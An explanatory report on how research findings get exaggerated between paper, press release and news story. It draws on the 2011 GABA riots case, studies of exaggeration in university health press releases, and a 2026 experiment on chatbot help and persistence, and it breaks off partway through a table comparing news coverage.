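# How press releases about AI and brain research are distorted as they circulate

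## How does a research result reach the public?

Most people learn about new research from news stories, many of which begin as press releases. A press release is a text that a university, scientific journal, company or other institution issues to win news coverage. At companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), a blog post or video often serves the same purpose. What a study seems to show can change as other people shorten, rewrite and repost the text.

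### The brain chemical and the riots

A small brain-imaging study from Cardiff University went through most of these stages in the summer of 2011. It appeared in *Biological Psychiatry* on 15 July, according to Psychiatric News' *Neurotransmitter Levels May Explain Variations in Impulsivity*. Its subject was GABA, a chemical that nerve cells use to quieten one another. In *Dorsolateral Prefrontal γ-Aminobutyric Acid in Men Predicts Individual Differences in Rash Impulsivity*, Boy, Evans and colleagues (2011) used a type of scan called magnetic resonance spectroscopy to estimate how much GABA healthy men had in one region at the front of the brain. Men with more GABA scored lower for "urgency", the tendency to act rashly when distressed or craving something. The result was the same in the first group of 12 men and a second group of 13. The abstract does not mention riots.

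A copy of Cardiff's press release survives on the science news site Medical Xpress as *GABA link to impulsive males* (2011). Its opening sentence goes further than the abstract. It suggests that low GABA could be why some men "act aggressively, drink and take drugs", whereas the abstract reports a correlation with a personality score in men with no history of substance dependence. The release also leaves out how many men took part, but it includes a statement from Frederic Boy, who led the study, that behaviour comes from a mix of genetic, social and environmental factors and that GABA may be one of the reasons. The release doesn't mention riots either.

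Then a police shooting set off riots in London and across England. On Tuesday 9 August the Press Association, a news agency that supplies stories to British newspapers, ran one headlined "Brain chemical lack 'spurs rioting'". The inner quotation marks implied that the researchers had used those words. They had not, and they protested in a Guardian article excerpted in the Mind Hacks blog post *Bad riot neuroscience* (2011). The Daily Mail ran a riot story the same day. On 10 August the Sun reported that a nose spray against drunkenness and brawling might be ten years away, according to Jones (2011) in *Media*, a column for the British Psychological Society. But Boy warned in the BBC's *Cardiff University on brain chemistry and aggression* that treating a GABA shortage could be difficult, because the chemical is found throughout the brain and raising it might have unforeseen effects.

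The Mail's writers added surprisingly little to the press release. In *Rioters have 'lower levels' of brain chemical* (2011), a blogger's copy of the article, a few lines about rioters precede text that closely follows the release, including Boy's statements. The Mail dropped the release's "could" and stated that men with low GABA were more prone to aggression, drink and drugs. It also changed the 25 men to "around 30" and called the journal "Biological Society". The same wrong journal name appears in a copy of the release on a Welsh website, Welsh Icons' *Link to men's impulsive brains uncovered by Cardiff scientists*, so both probably drew on a common text.

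Petroc Sumner, who co-wrote the study, told Columbia Journalism Review that journalists made the leap from impulsivity to self-control to rioting, and that nobody asked his team for an interview about the findings. The press release supports his account of the riots, but it mentioned aggression, drink and drugs, which gave the tabloids some basis for a link with violence. A Mind Hacks reader posted its first sentence in the comments and suggested that the researchers look at their own part in the coverage, which seems fair. The BBC also reported that Boy was sharing the findings with the health service in Wales to see whether they could help predict violence against medical staff.

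The Sun retracted its story after a formal complaint. The Mail corrected its news article but left up an opinion piece with a misleading caption, and by then versions of the story had appeared in India, Russia and Malaysia. Sumner and his colleagues decided to stop arguing about the press and collect data. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, found that most of the exaggeration they detected in health news was already in the press releases. In the riots case, which prompted the research, journalists had added a claim of their own, but Sumner told Hughes (2014), in *The Power of a Press Release*, that this "doesn't happen very often".

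### Who writes and who approves

The usual route has eight stages, though plenty of results skip some of them or take them out of order.

| Stage | Who writes | Who approves | The GABA study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | The researchers | Journal editors, advised by peer reviewers | *Biological Psychiatry* |
| Press release | Usually a press officer | Usually the researchers, then the institution | Cardiff University |
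| Distribution service | In most cases nobody new | Staff who check eligibility but not accuracy | Not known |
| Wire story | An agency reporter | The agency's editors | Press Association |
| News outlet | A reporter, often with someone else on the headline | The outlet's editors | Daily Mail, Sun, BBC |
| Aggregator | Mostly the author of the text it reuses | The site's staff, if anyone | Medical Xpress |
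| Blog or social post | Anyone | Nobody else, as a rule | A blogger's copy of the Mail |
| Chatbot summary | A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots | Nobody | None in 2011 |

The scientists' control ends at the second stage. After that, they may get a phone call, but they have no right to see the text.

Much AI research reaches the public as preprints, which are papers that researchers post publicly before peer review. No referee reviews a preprint at this first stage, so the researchers alone decide how strongly to word their claims.

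How carefully a release is prepared depends on the press officer. Matt Shipman, then at North Carolina State University, described a thorough process to Hughes. He met the researcher, asked what led to the work and what might follow from it, then sent the researcher a draft to approve, asking them to check the emphasis, context and tone as well as the facts. Other press officers are much less rigorous, in Hughes's experience, and some have bosses who judge them by the number of stories in big outlets. Because scientists approve most university releases before they go out, Sumner and colleagues place most of the responsibility for exaggeration on the scientists and warn against simply moving the blame from journalists to press officers.

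Many releases then go to a distribution service. EurekAlert!, run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, is a large one where institutions pay to post releases and journalists can log in to read them early. Early access is subject to an embargo, a period in which reporters have the paper and the release but agree not to publish. Journals and conference organisers decide when the embargo ends, and the release then moves automatically to the public feed (EurekAlert!, 2018). The embargo gives reporters some time to prepare, and rival outlets tend to publish at the same moment.

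A listing on EurekAlert! does not guarantee that a release is accurate. Under the service's *Content Eligibility Guidelines*, staff do not review the science, and the institution that submits a release is solely responsible for its content. The guidelines do exclude some releases, including those about preprints and papers still under review. Oliveira, Hafiz and colleagues compared four services in *Science News Agencies in science communication*. They found that the Science Media Centre in Britain seeks comments from experts who were not involved in the study, while Bori, a Brazilian agency, produces its texts under its own guidelines on impact and diversity. EurekAlert! and the European service AlphaGalileo distribute what institutions send them, for a fee. All four also publish material on the open web, so a press release can reach an ordinary reader without going through a journalist.

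Within a newsroom, the reporter who writes a story may not write its headline. At the magazine Science News, at least one editor sees even a short story before publication, but the web and social media team writes the headlines. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop heard from reporters whose coverage had annoyed her that they did not write the headlines either. She replied in Times Higher Education's *Trial by error* that they ought to check them, since the headline is the part that "screeches" at the reader. The headline is also the part most likely to circulate without the rest of the story, because a link on social media may show little else.

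Aggregators, sites that repost or rewrite other people's news and do little reporting themselves, can stay closer to the original text than newspapers do. Two days after the riot headlines, Medical Xpress posted Cardiff's text, which didn't mention riots, and named the university as the provider. An aggregator that starts from a wire story will copy the wire story just as readily. A chatbot may draw on any of the earlier versions, and no person checks its answer before the user reads it.

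### When the announcer is also the seller

University press releases warrant caution because universities want attention, students and grants, but there is usually a paper that others can read and a journal has reviewed. A company may have only a technical report, a preprint, a demonstration video or the announcement itself. Its own staff write the announcement and its managers approve it. The people who describe what a product can do also profit when customers and investors believe them.

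The claims may still be true, but without a paper, outsiders can check them only against the product, if the company has released it. Companies also have less need for the science services. EurekAlert! accepts "business announcements", such as partnerships, patents and regulatory approvals, without requiring peer review, but a well-known firm can post on its own site and expect reporters to notice.

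AI now writes some press releases. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimates how much text in corporate press releases AI had written or altered. Before ChatGPT launched, the estimate was about 2 to 3 per cent on three commercial release services, which the researchers attribute to false positives in their method. By late 2023, it had passed 25 per cent on one of the three, Newswire. Scientific publishers have been more reluctant. EurekAlert! bars AI-generated text, with occasional exceptions, and the press team of the journal *Science* decided against using ChatGPT to write releases after testing it for a year, according to The Last Word on Nothing's *Why Science's press team won't be using AI to write releases*.

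### Distortion, exaggeration and the trouble with the yardstick

Distortion is any difference between what a finding is said to show and what the research showed. It can overstate the finding, as "spurs rioting" did, or understate it, as a headline would if it reported a real but modest effect as "no effect".

Exaggeration is a distortion that makes a claim stronger or broader than the one in the paper. Sumner and colleagues give the example of a paper reporting that drinking wine is associated with higher cancer rates. A press release stating that wine increases cancer risk would exaggerate this finding, because people who drink wine may differ from others in ways that explain the higher rates.

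Spin is wording in a paper or press release that makes results look better than the data warrant, though every number may be correct. For example, if a drug trial fails to show the benefit it was set up to find, the abstract might open with the one subgroup of patients who improved.

Boy gave the BBC a good caveat about his study's limits when he called his measurements a snapshot of GABA levels on a single day.

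Uptake means whether a release leads to news stories, and how many. *Regional disparities in US media coverage of archaeology research* (Alex, Ji and Flad, 2025) checked 15 American news sources for stories about 1,155 archaeology papers. Of the 224 papers with a release on EurekAlert!, 158 (71 per cent) got coverage, compared with 209 (22 per cent) of the 931 without one.

Researchers normally measure exaggeration by comparing a press release or news story with the research paper. Sumner and colleagues did not try to judge whether each claim was justified, because they were not experts in every field they covered and experts disagree anyway. They asked only whether the release or story went beyond the paper. This makes the coding practical, but it misses overstatements in the paper itself and in stories that repeat them. It also counts a release as exaggerated if it describes a result correctly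 but the paper was overcautious. Sumner and colleagues think missed overstatements are the more common problem, given the pressure on scientists to publish, and that their figures are therefore probably too low.

The GABA paper's abstract ends with the claim that the findings "clarify the relationship between GABA and a wide range of psychiatric disorders". That is a broad claim to base on 25 healthy men, but a press officer who copied it would not have exaggerated what the paper says.

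The archaeology study reports that a EurekAlert! release "increased" the likelihood of coverage about four times. Releases were not assigned at random, so part of the gap may exist because press officers choose papers that reporters would have wanted anyway. The "four times" is also an odds ratio, which here means the odds of coverage with a release divided by the odds without one. With a release, the odds were 158 to 66, or about 2.4. Without one, they were 209 to 722, or about 0.29. The first is roughly eight times the second, and the ratio falls to about four after adjusting for the journal, the year, the region and the period studied. But odds are not the same as likelihood. Before any adjustment, 71% of papers with a release were covered, compared with 22% of those without, a factor of just over three. A news story reporting that a press release makes coverage four times as likely would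 be wrong to present the association as an effect and the odds ratio as a ratio of likelihoods, but a coder comparing the story with the paper would mark it as accurate.

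## How much exaggeration is already in the press release?

In British health research, roughly a third of university press releases on the relevant kinds of study went further than the paper, and most news stories that overstated a finding followed a release that had also overstated it. The evidence is strongest for releases that present a correlation as a cause, and much weaker for exaggerated health advice. Nobody seems to have done an equivalent count for AI.

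### The 2011 university releases

Sumner and colleagues collected all 462 press releases that 20 leading British research universities issued in 2011 about published studies with possible relevance to human health. They matched each release with its journal paper and any print or online stories in the national press, 668 stories in total. Coding each paper with its release and stories took three to four hours. A second coder repeated about a quarter of the work and agreed with the first 91% of the time.

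The coders rated advice on four levels: none, implicit advice, explicit advice to someone other than the reader (such as doctors), and explicit advice to the reader or the public. If a paper recommended a test to clinicians and the press release advised patients to ask for it, the coders counted the release as exaggerated because its advice was one level higher.

The coders rated causal claims on a seven-point scale, but only for observational studies, where researchers record what people do without intervening. The bottom two points were for texts that made no statement about a relationship or denied that there was one. Above them came "associated with", then the vaguer "linked to", then "might increase", "can increase" and finally "increases". The coders took the strongest statement in the paper's abstract or discussion and compared it with the headline and first two sentences of the release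 or story. This is lenient towards press officers, because a release that takes the boldest sentence from deep in the discussion and makes it the headline still counts as accurate.

For research on animals, cells or computer simulations, the main statements were checked for claims about humans. These could be explicit, as in "a pregnant woman's stress", or implicit, as in a line about a mother's stress affecting "her unborn baby", which most readers would assume is human. A release was not counted as exaggerated if it repeated a conclusion about humans that the paper itself drew.

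By these measures, 40% of releases exaggerated advice (33% to 46%), 33% exaggerated causal claims (26% to 40%) and 36% exaggerated the relevance to humans (28% to 46%). The ranges in parentheses are 95% confidence intervals, which allow for chance in the sampling.

Each percentage has a different base. The 40% is 85 of the 213 releases for which the paper, the release or the coverage contained any advice. The 33% is 60 of the 182 releases about correlational findings, and the 36% is 38 of the 105 about non-human studies. Between 18% and 40% of all 462 releases contained at least one of the three exaggerations, depending on how many contained more than one. The paper's discussion section says that 33% to 40% of the releases "contained exaggerated statements", which sounds like a result for the whole sample.

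Most of these exaggerations were also small. A typical one replaces "related to" with "boosts". Sumner and his colleagues have no evidence that press officers were deliberately exaggerating, and they suggest that some of the exaggeration comes from trying to write short, direct sentences.

### From the release to the news

News stories were much more likely to contain exaggeration when the press release did. Exaggerated advice appeared in 58% of stories when the release contained it and in 17% when it didn't. The figures were 81% and 18% for exaggerated causal claims, and 86% and 10% for exaggerated relevance to humans.

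The published odds ratios look far more dramatic than the percentages: 6.5 for advice (interval 3.5 to 12), 20 for causal claims (7.6 to 51) and 56 for human relevance (15 to 211). For causal claims, 81% of stories exaggerated when the release did and 18% when it did not, so exaggeration was about four and a half times as common. The odds ratio instead compares odds, which were 81 to 19, or about 4.3, with an exaggerated release and 18 to 82, or about 0.22, without one. Dividing 4.3 by 0.22 gives between 19 and 20, and the paper's figure before rounding is 19.7.

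The two measures differ because odds climb steeply as a percentage approaches 100. If the 81% had been 90%, the odds would have more than doubled, from 4.3 to 9, although exaggerated stories would have been only a ninth more common. So a story was about nine times as likely to present findings in mice as findings about people, even though the odds ratio was 56. That result is based on only 48 press releases, which is why its interval is so wide.

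For advice, causal claims and human relevance alike, most of the exaggerated stories followed a release with the same kind of exaggeration. Multiplying the published rates by the number of stories gives roughly 100 of 132 stories for exaggerated advice, 75 of 105 for causal claims, and 40 of 47 for human relevance. These figures are approximate because the published rates adjust for several stories coming from one release. The other exaggerated stories, between one in seven and three in ten of each kind, followed a university release that had not exaggerated in that way. Some of those reporters may have been working from a separate release by the journal.

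Reporters also corrected some exaggerations, or at least left them out. More than 40% of the stories that followed a release with exaggerated advice did not repeat the exaggeration.

### What held up in later samples

Famous journals may not need to compete for attention as universities do. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) applied the same coding to 534 releases issued in 2011 by the Lancet, the British Medical Journal, Science, Nature and four specialist Nature journals. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) returned to the original 20 universities and examined 348 releases from the first halves of 2014 and 2015. This time two people coded every item.

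| Type of exaggeration | Releases | Releases that exaggerate | News that exaggerates, after an exaggerated release | News that exaggerates, after other releases | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Universities, 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 (3.5 to 12) |
| Advice | Journals, 2011 | 23% | 46% | 25% | 2.4 (1.3 to 4.5) |
| Advice | Universities, 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% | 0.7 (0.3 to 1.5) |
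| Correlation to cause | Universities, 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 (7.6 to 51) |
| Correlation to cause | Journals, 2011 | 21% | 80% | 26% | 11 (3.9 to 30) |
| Correlation to cause | Universities, 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% | 24 (9.0 to 62) |
| Animals to humans | Universities, 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 (15 to 211) |
| Animals to humans | Journals, 2011 | 11% | Too few to analyse | Too few to analyse | None |
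| Animals to humans | Universities, 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% | 27 (6.1 to 116) |

In all three samples, about four in five news stories exaggerated causal claims when the press release had, compared with between 16% and 26% when it hadn't. A reanalysis that ignored differences between "associated", "linked" and "might", which readers do not reliably tell apart, produced lower overall rates of exaggeration, but exaggeration in the stories was still associated with exaggeration in the releases.

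The advice result did not replicate. In 2014–15, stories were slightly more likely to contain exaggerated advice when the release did not, a difference well within chance. Bratton and colleagues think the measure is at fault. Suppose a study links chocolate with a lower risk of disease, and the press officer sensibly adds that people should not overindulge. If the paper gave no such advice, the coders have to mark the addition as exaggeration, although it makes the release more cautious. Advice to doctors may also need rewording for the public. The measures also differed between the two studies, since the replication used three levels of advice where the original had used four, with no separate level for implicit advice. The figures of 40% and 51% are therefore poor evidence of hype.

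A plausible explanation for the fall in animal exaggeration, from 36% to 21%, is that universities became more open about animal research. Researchers and press officers told the team that one reason for not mentioning animals was to avoid identifying a university's animal laboratories. Most of the universities in the sample had since signed the Concordat on Openness on Animal Research, a 2014 British agreement that commits them to mention animals in relevant press releases. The timing is consistent with this explanation, and a 2012 declaration had already encouraged openness. But the comparison of the two periods had no control group, so it can't establish what caused the fall. Causal claims may have become more cautious too, since *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports a fall in overstatements from 28% to 13% between 2014 and 2015.

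Journals exaggerated less than universities on every measure in their 2011 press releases. This doesn't fit well with some scientists' belief that they restrain overexcited press officers, because authors usually have less say in a journal's release than in their own university's. Sumner and colleagues suggest that a few elite journals with regular publication dates have less need to compete for attention.

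These three studies share several authors and a coding scheme, so they are not independent tests. According to Bratton and colleagues, a Dutch team, Schat and colleagues, examined 129 university releases and 185 news stories from 2015 and also found a strong relationship between exaggeration in the two. In *Measuring Correlation-to-Causation Exaggeration in Press Releases* (2020), Yu, Wang and colleagues trained software to classify claims and ran it on a much larger sample, 16,431 pairs of health papers and releases from 2008 to 2020. They found exaggerated causal claims in 22% of them. Universities exaggerated one and a half times as often as journals, and exaggeration declined slightly over the years. Their definition was narrower than Sumner's because a release had to state a cause outright, so "may increase" did not count. Given that difference, the two estimates are reasonably close.

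### Exaggeration that starts with the scientists

*Press Releases by Academic Medical Centers* (Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues, 2009), which predates the Cardiff work, examined a random sample of 200 releases that 20 American medical centres issued in 2005. Coders judged that 29% exaggerated the importance of the findings. The rate was 41% for releases about animal and laboratory studies and 18% for those about human studies. Sixty-four releases claimed that an animal or laboratory study was relevant to human health, but only 6 of them warned that the results might not apply to people.

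The scientists were closely involved in the releases. All 20 centres said that investigators routinely requested releases, and all asked investigators to approve them. Nearly every release quoted an investigator, and the coders thought 26% of those quotations overstated the importance of the research. After one study of mice with skin cancer, a scientist spoke of a possible drug against human tumours "without significant side effects", but the study had tested neither the benefit nor the side effects in people.

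Columbia Journalism Review objected at the time that press releases are supposed to attract reporters, and that the study implied press offices rather than journalists were responsible for bad reporting. The objection has some merit, because Woloshin and his colleagues acknowledge that they did not look at any news coverage, so they could not show that any exaggeration reached the news. They also judged importance themselves instead of comparing the release with the paper's wording. This let them catch inflated claims that were already in the paper, but it made the result depend more on the coders' opinions.

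Some papers contain inflated claims, which often reappear in their press releases. Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012), in *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, examined 70 trials that had a release on EurekAlert!. They looked for spin in the conclusions of each abstract, such as failing to mention a main result that was not statistically significant. They found it in 28 abstracts, and 26 of the matching releases (93%) also had spin. Of the 42 releases whose abstracts had no spin, only 7 (17%) had any.

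News coverage was available for 41 of the trials, and 21 of the stories contained spin. The abstract was free of spin in only four of those 21 cases. The press office mostly passed on what the researchers had written and a journal had accepted, so it was hardly the origin of the problem here. Many of these releases would have counted as faithful under the Cardiff method.

Yavchitz's team also tested whether spin affects readers' judgement. Separate pairs of assessors judged whether each treatment looked beneficial from either the full paper or the press release. They judged 54% of the treatments beneficial from the papers and 79% from the releases. They overestimated the benefit from 19 releases and underestimated it from 3. Coding spin is partly subjective, and the two reviewers agreed only moderately before they settled their differences, but a gap of 25 percentage points is hard to explain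 by that alone.

Sumner and colleagues report that, in a preliminary survey, a "surprising number" of scientists were willing to say that their own press releases had been exaggerated.

### Does exaggeration win coverage?

Exaggerated press releases got little, if any, extra newspaper coverage in the 2011 university sample, although coverage is the obvious reason to exaggerate. Newspapers covered 59% of releases with exaggerated advice and 52% of the others. The figures were 57% and 50% for causal claims, and 50% and 43% for human relevance. None of these differences was statistically significant. The universities that exaggerated most also did not get the most coverage.

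The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that there was no difference, because the confidence intervals in that sample allow for an advantage of more than 20 percentage points for exaggerated releases. The later studies had mixed results. Journal releases with exaggerated advice got less coverage than the others (34% against 53%), while those with exaggerated causal claims got more (66% against 49%), although the second gap could be chance. In the 2014–15 university sample, exaggerated releases had an advantage of 12 points for advice, 1 for causal claims and 9 for human relevance, but all three differences could easily be chance.

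Exaggerated releases got more coverage in seven of the eight comparisons. Some releases appear in more than one comparison, so this is weaker evidence than seven out of eight independent results would be, but it still fits a modest advantage better than none. In the two causal samples from 2011 combined, 57 of 95 exaggerated releases (60%) got coverage, compared with 124 of 251 others (49%), a difference that chance could also explain. The Dutch study found that exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news, with an interval from 1.02 (almost no effect) to 2.04. It is fair to conclude that exaggerated releases get little or no extra coverage, but saying they get none goes too far.

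We also don't know how much coverage the same releases would have received without the exaggeration. If press officers use stronger wording when a study is dull, exaggeration might increase coverage without the figures showing it. Bratton and colleagues report an experiment that avoided this problem by giving trainee journalists sets of releases that differed only in the strength of the causal claim and in whether they included a caveat. Neither difference affected which stories the trainees picked. The trainees said they chose stories based on the appeal of the topic and the size of the audience.

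Caveats also do not appear to reduce news coverage. They are rare, so the 2016 study pooled the university and journal samples to get 996 releases. Only 14% of releases with a causal statement attached a caveat to it, and 15% of those with explicit advice did so. Newspapers covered 63% of the releases with a causal caveat and 47% of those without. For advice, they covered 48% of the releases with a caveat and 56% of those without, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The causal results count against the fear that a caveat will prevent coverage, but they do not show that caveats attract reporters, because press officers may have added them mainly to stories they already expected to do well.

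Reporters were also more likely to include a caveat about a causal claim when the press release had one. In those cases 46% of the stories included a caveat, compared with 10% when the release had none. (The paper's abstract gives the odds ratio as 9.5 and its results section gives 7.6, but only 7.6 matches these percentages.) Caveats did not counteract exaggeration, since exaggerated releases were no more or less likely than others to have one.

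### Is the release really the cause?

All of these counts show exaggeration in both press releases and news stories, but they do not show that one caused the other. Sumner and colleagues point out that some papers might simply be easy to exaggerate, so a press officer and a reporter would make the same leap even if neither had read the other's work. For example, both might use the verb "protects" when describing a study of coffee and heart disease.

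The press release and the news story may also both get the exaggeration from the scientist. Someone who tells the press officer that a food improves memory may tell a reporter the same thing over the phone. Toning down the release would then do little good, because the exaggeration would reach the newspaper anyway. The coders worked from published texts, so they couldn't know what anyone said in an interview.

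Copying probably still explains much of the pattern. Reporters take specific material from releases, including quotations and facts about the study. The 2016 study also looked at justifications, sentences that explain why a claim is warranted, for example because the researchers allowed for body weight. These appeared in 48% of stories when the release justified its statement about a relationship, and in about 4% when it did not. Reporters working independently from the papers would be unlikely to produce such a gap. Journalists also copy from releases outside health coverage. Aike Vonk compared dozens of releases about plastic in the ocean with more than a hundred news articles and found that journalists often copied much of the release, including the university's framing and quotations, according to Utrecht University's *How universities themselves contribute to the spread of misinformation*.

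Experiments have been less helpful than hoped. In *Examining exaggerated claims in science communication*, Bratton (2018) asked journalism students to write stories from releases with altered wording. The alterations made no difference to what the students wrote, which is evidence against a simple causal link between the wording of releases and the wording of news. However, Bratton suspects that the students were behaving as they would in class, all responding to the same instruction, so the experiment may not have reflected the variety of real newsrooms. A randomised trial with real press offices should have been more realistic, but the planned comparison failed because too many releases did not end up with their assigned wording.

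In *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases*, Wright, Pei and colleagues (2022) used software to score how closely 26,784 news stories matched 12,147 papers in medicine, biology, psychology and computer science. Press releases and specialist science outlets stayed closer to the papers than general news did. This complicates the case against press releases, because it means a good deal changes after the release. Much of that change may be harmless simplification, since the score measures how similar the information is, not whether a claim was exaggerated. Journalists also tended to state findings from the abstract less strongly than the paper did, while overstating those from its limitations section.

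An exaggerated release probably makes exaggerated coverage more likely, at least for causal claims, but the size of the effect is unknown. The odds ratio of 20 does not measure it, because that figure also includes whatever the paper and the scientist contributed.

### What is known about AI

No published study appears to have compared a large sample of press releases about AI with the papers behind them. The figure of a third is for British health research in 2011, and there is no good reason to assume it applies to computer science or to company announcements.

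The coding scheme would not transfer easily either. Health papers often report a relationship between two things, so a coder can check whether "associated with" has become "causes". Many computer science papers present a new system or method, and the tempting exaggeration is to treat a score on one test as a general ability. The seven-point scale would miss this. When a company publishes only an announcement, there is also no paper to compare it with.

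The closest count compares papers directly with news stories and tweets, leaving out press releases. For *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) had people with relevant degrees rate pairs of statements, including 168 pairs from computer science. In that field, 18.5% of the reports turned a weaker claim into a causal one, compared with 11% to 14% in biology, medicine and psychology. The report stated the finding with more certainty than the paper in 43.5% of the computer science pairs, compared with 29% to 32% in the other fields. But computer science findings were less likely than the others to be made more general.

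These percentages are uncertain, partly because the raters often disagreed. In computer science, their agreement on causality, certainty and generality was between 0.15 and 0.20, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wührl and colleagues also removed pairs in which the report was almost identical to the paper, so the sample leaves out many of the most faithful reports and probably makes change look more common than it is. This affects the comparison between fields less than it affects the absolute rates.

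There is better evidence that some AI papers are exaggerated before any press officer sees them. Yuan and Tan's *Unravelling the Spin and Selective Reporting in Medical AI Research* reviewed 423 medical AI studies from 2023. In 56% of them, the abstract's conclusions focused selectively on significant results. In 24%, the authors made recommendations for clinical practice without testing the system on outside data in the same study. The review also found "strong statements", such as "clearly shows", in 71%, but this is weaker evidence of exaggeration because such statements are sometimes justified. If medical AI releases follow their abstracts as closely as the releases in Yavchitz's sample did, comparing releases with papers would miss much of the exaggeration.

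Researchers from NYU Langone Health and elsewhere compared the marketing of 119 medical AI devices with the summaries on which the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared them, according to Becker's Hospital Review. They found a discrepancy for 12.6% of the devices and classed another 6.7% as contentious, while about 81% were consistent. The discrepancy rate is lower than in the university releases, but a regulator had already set down what each of these devices was cleared to do. There is usually no such document against which to check an AI laboratory's announcement of a new model.

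Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen found in *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) that three leading American newspapers were mostly cautious about AI and tended to write more about present uses than speculative futures. Stories were more positive in tone when only an AI tool's developers or vendors discussed it.

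## What happened to two studies of AI and thinking on their way to the headlines?

In 2026 a study of people doing fractions online became a news story about AI impairing "brain performance", although the researchers had not measured brain activity. A year earlier, a small study that did record brain signals led to headlines about "brain rot", a phrase the researchers had not used. Journalists added some of the exaggeration in both cases, but some of the strong wording came from the researchers.

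### Three experiments with a disappearing chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do worse on their own after a chatbot has helped them. The researchers ran three experiments with a total of 1,222 Americans, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each experiment, they randomly chose who got an AI assistant (OpenAI's GPT-5, in a sidebar) for most of the problems. They then removed the assistant, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People could skip any problem.

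| Experiment | Task | People analysed | Final problems solved (AI group / control) | Final problems skipped (AI group / control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fractions | 307 | 57% / 73% | 20% / 11% |
| 2 | Fractions | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% (not significant) |
| 3 | Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

In the first experiment, the assistant had the solution to each of the first 12 problems, so people could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The AI group then did much worse on the last three problems, but the comparison has a flaw. To leave out people who couldn't do fractions at all, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People in the AI group could reach three by copying from the assistant. Together with a simple attention check, the rule removed 41 of the 163 people in the control group (25%) but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group (3%).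 It therefore removed many of the weakest people from the control group but not from the AI group.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the gap. It could even explain the entire gap. If none of the 47 excluded people would have solved any of the final problems, including them would give both groups an average of about 55%. That is an extreme assumption, but it shows how little the first experiment can establish on its own.

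The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed the flaw. Everyone first tried three easy fraction problems without help, and the researchers used the results to exclude 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. The control group also got a sidebar, showing solutions they had already seen, so that both groups had something removed from the screen before the final problems. The gap in solved problems shrank from 16 percentage points to 6. With three final problems each, that is about one more unsolved problem for every five or six people. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.020), and it remained when the researchers kept only people who had solved all three easy problems.

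The difference in skipping was no longer clear. The AI group skipped 10% of the final problems and the control group skipped 7% (P = 0.239). If the assistant had no effect on skipping, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 24% of the time.

In the third experiment, 201 people read pairs of short texts and answered multiple-choice questions like those on the SAT, an American college admissions test. The AI group had help with five questions and then did three alone. They solved fewer of those three and skipped more, and both differences were significant. Here the researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts in that time.

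The AI group solved fewer problems in all three experiments, and there is decent evidence for a small, immediate drop in performance. The evidence on persistence is weaker. The AI group skipped more problems each time, so some effect on skipping is plausible, but the difference was significant only in the flawed experiment and the smallest one.

### Did the AI users lose anything?

The control group got practice that many of the AI users missed. They worked through the earlier problems themselves and, in the fraction experiments, saw the correct solution after a mistake. In both fraction experiments, one of the three final problems was an exact repeat of an earlier one, so someone who had worked it out by hand had an obvious advantage over someone who had copied the answer. Part of the gap is therefore probably due to improvement in the control group, whereas "erode", the verb in much of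 the coverage, suggests that the AI users lost an ability they already had.

The second experiment offers a partial check because it measured people before they got any help. Those who mainly asked the AI for answers scored 10 percentage points lower on the final problems than on the easy ones at the start. However, two of the three final problems took several steps and the easy ones took only one, so the lower score doesn't show that any skill had faded. The control group's score hardly changed even though the problems had become harder, as one would expect if practice had helped them.

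In the second experiment, results varied with how people used the AI. The 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, the 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, and the 12% who had not used the assistant solved 89%. The control group solved 77%. These differences don't show that asking for hints is safe or that asking for answers is harmful, because people chose for themselves how to use the assistant. The 37 people who didn't use it had much the same experience as the control group, yet scored 12 points higher, probably because they were better at fractions or more willing to make an effort. The people who asked for answers may have been less willing to make an effort from the start. The groups had similar scores on the three easy problems, but those were a crude test of ability and an even cruder one of effort. Liu and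 colleagues themselves warn that these comparisons are not necessarily causal.

It is also unclear what skipping measures. Participants received a flat $2.60 or $3.40, whatever they answered. The researchers see this as a strength, because someone who can guess without penalty and still skips has decided not to engage. But skipping had no penalty either, and a person who wants to finish a 13-minute online task has little reason to struggle with a fraction problem. A student whose grade depends on the answer might behave differently.

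Participants got the final problems immediately after losing access to the assistant. Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether the effect would last for hours or days, or whether daily use would make it stronger or weaker.

### How the wording changed

Five news stories show how much descriptions of the same experiments could change: The Decoder's *Just ten minutes of using AI as an answer machine …*; Engadget's *There's yet another study about how bad AI is for our brains*; Cramer's *Cognitive scientists found using AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance* (2026), in the business magazine Fast Company; Science and Technology Daily's *用10分钟AI，人类专注力就打折* (2026), a Chinese report whose headline means roughly "Ten minutes of AI cuts human concentration"; and Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes for AI assistance to erode your motivation* (2026).

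| Outlet | Wording | Added or changed | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder | AI can "measurably erode" skills | Called this the first large-scale causal evidence | That the effect may not last |
| Engadget | "made people dependent on the technology" | Dependence, "burnout" and a cut-off "halfway" through | The unclear skipping result and the flat payment |
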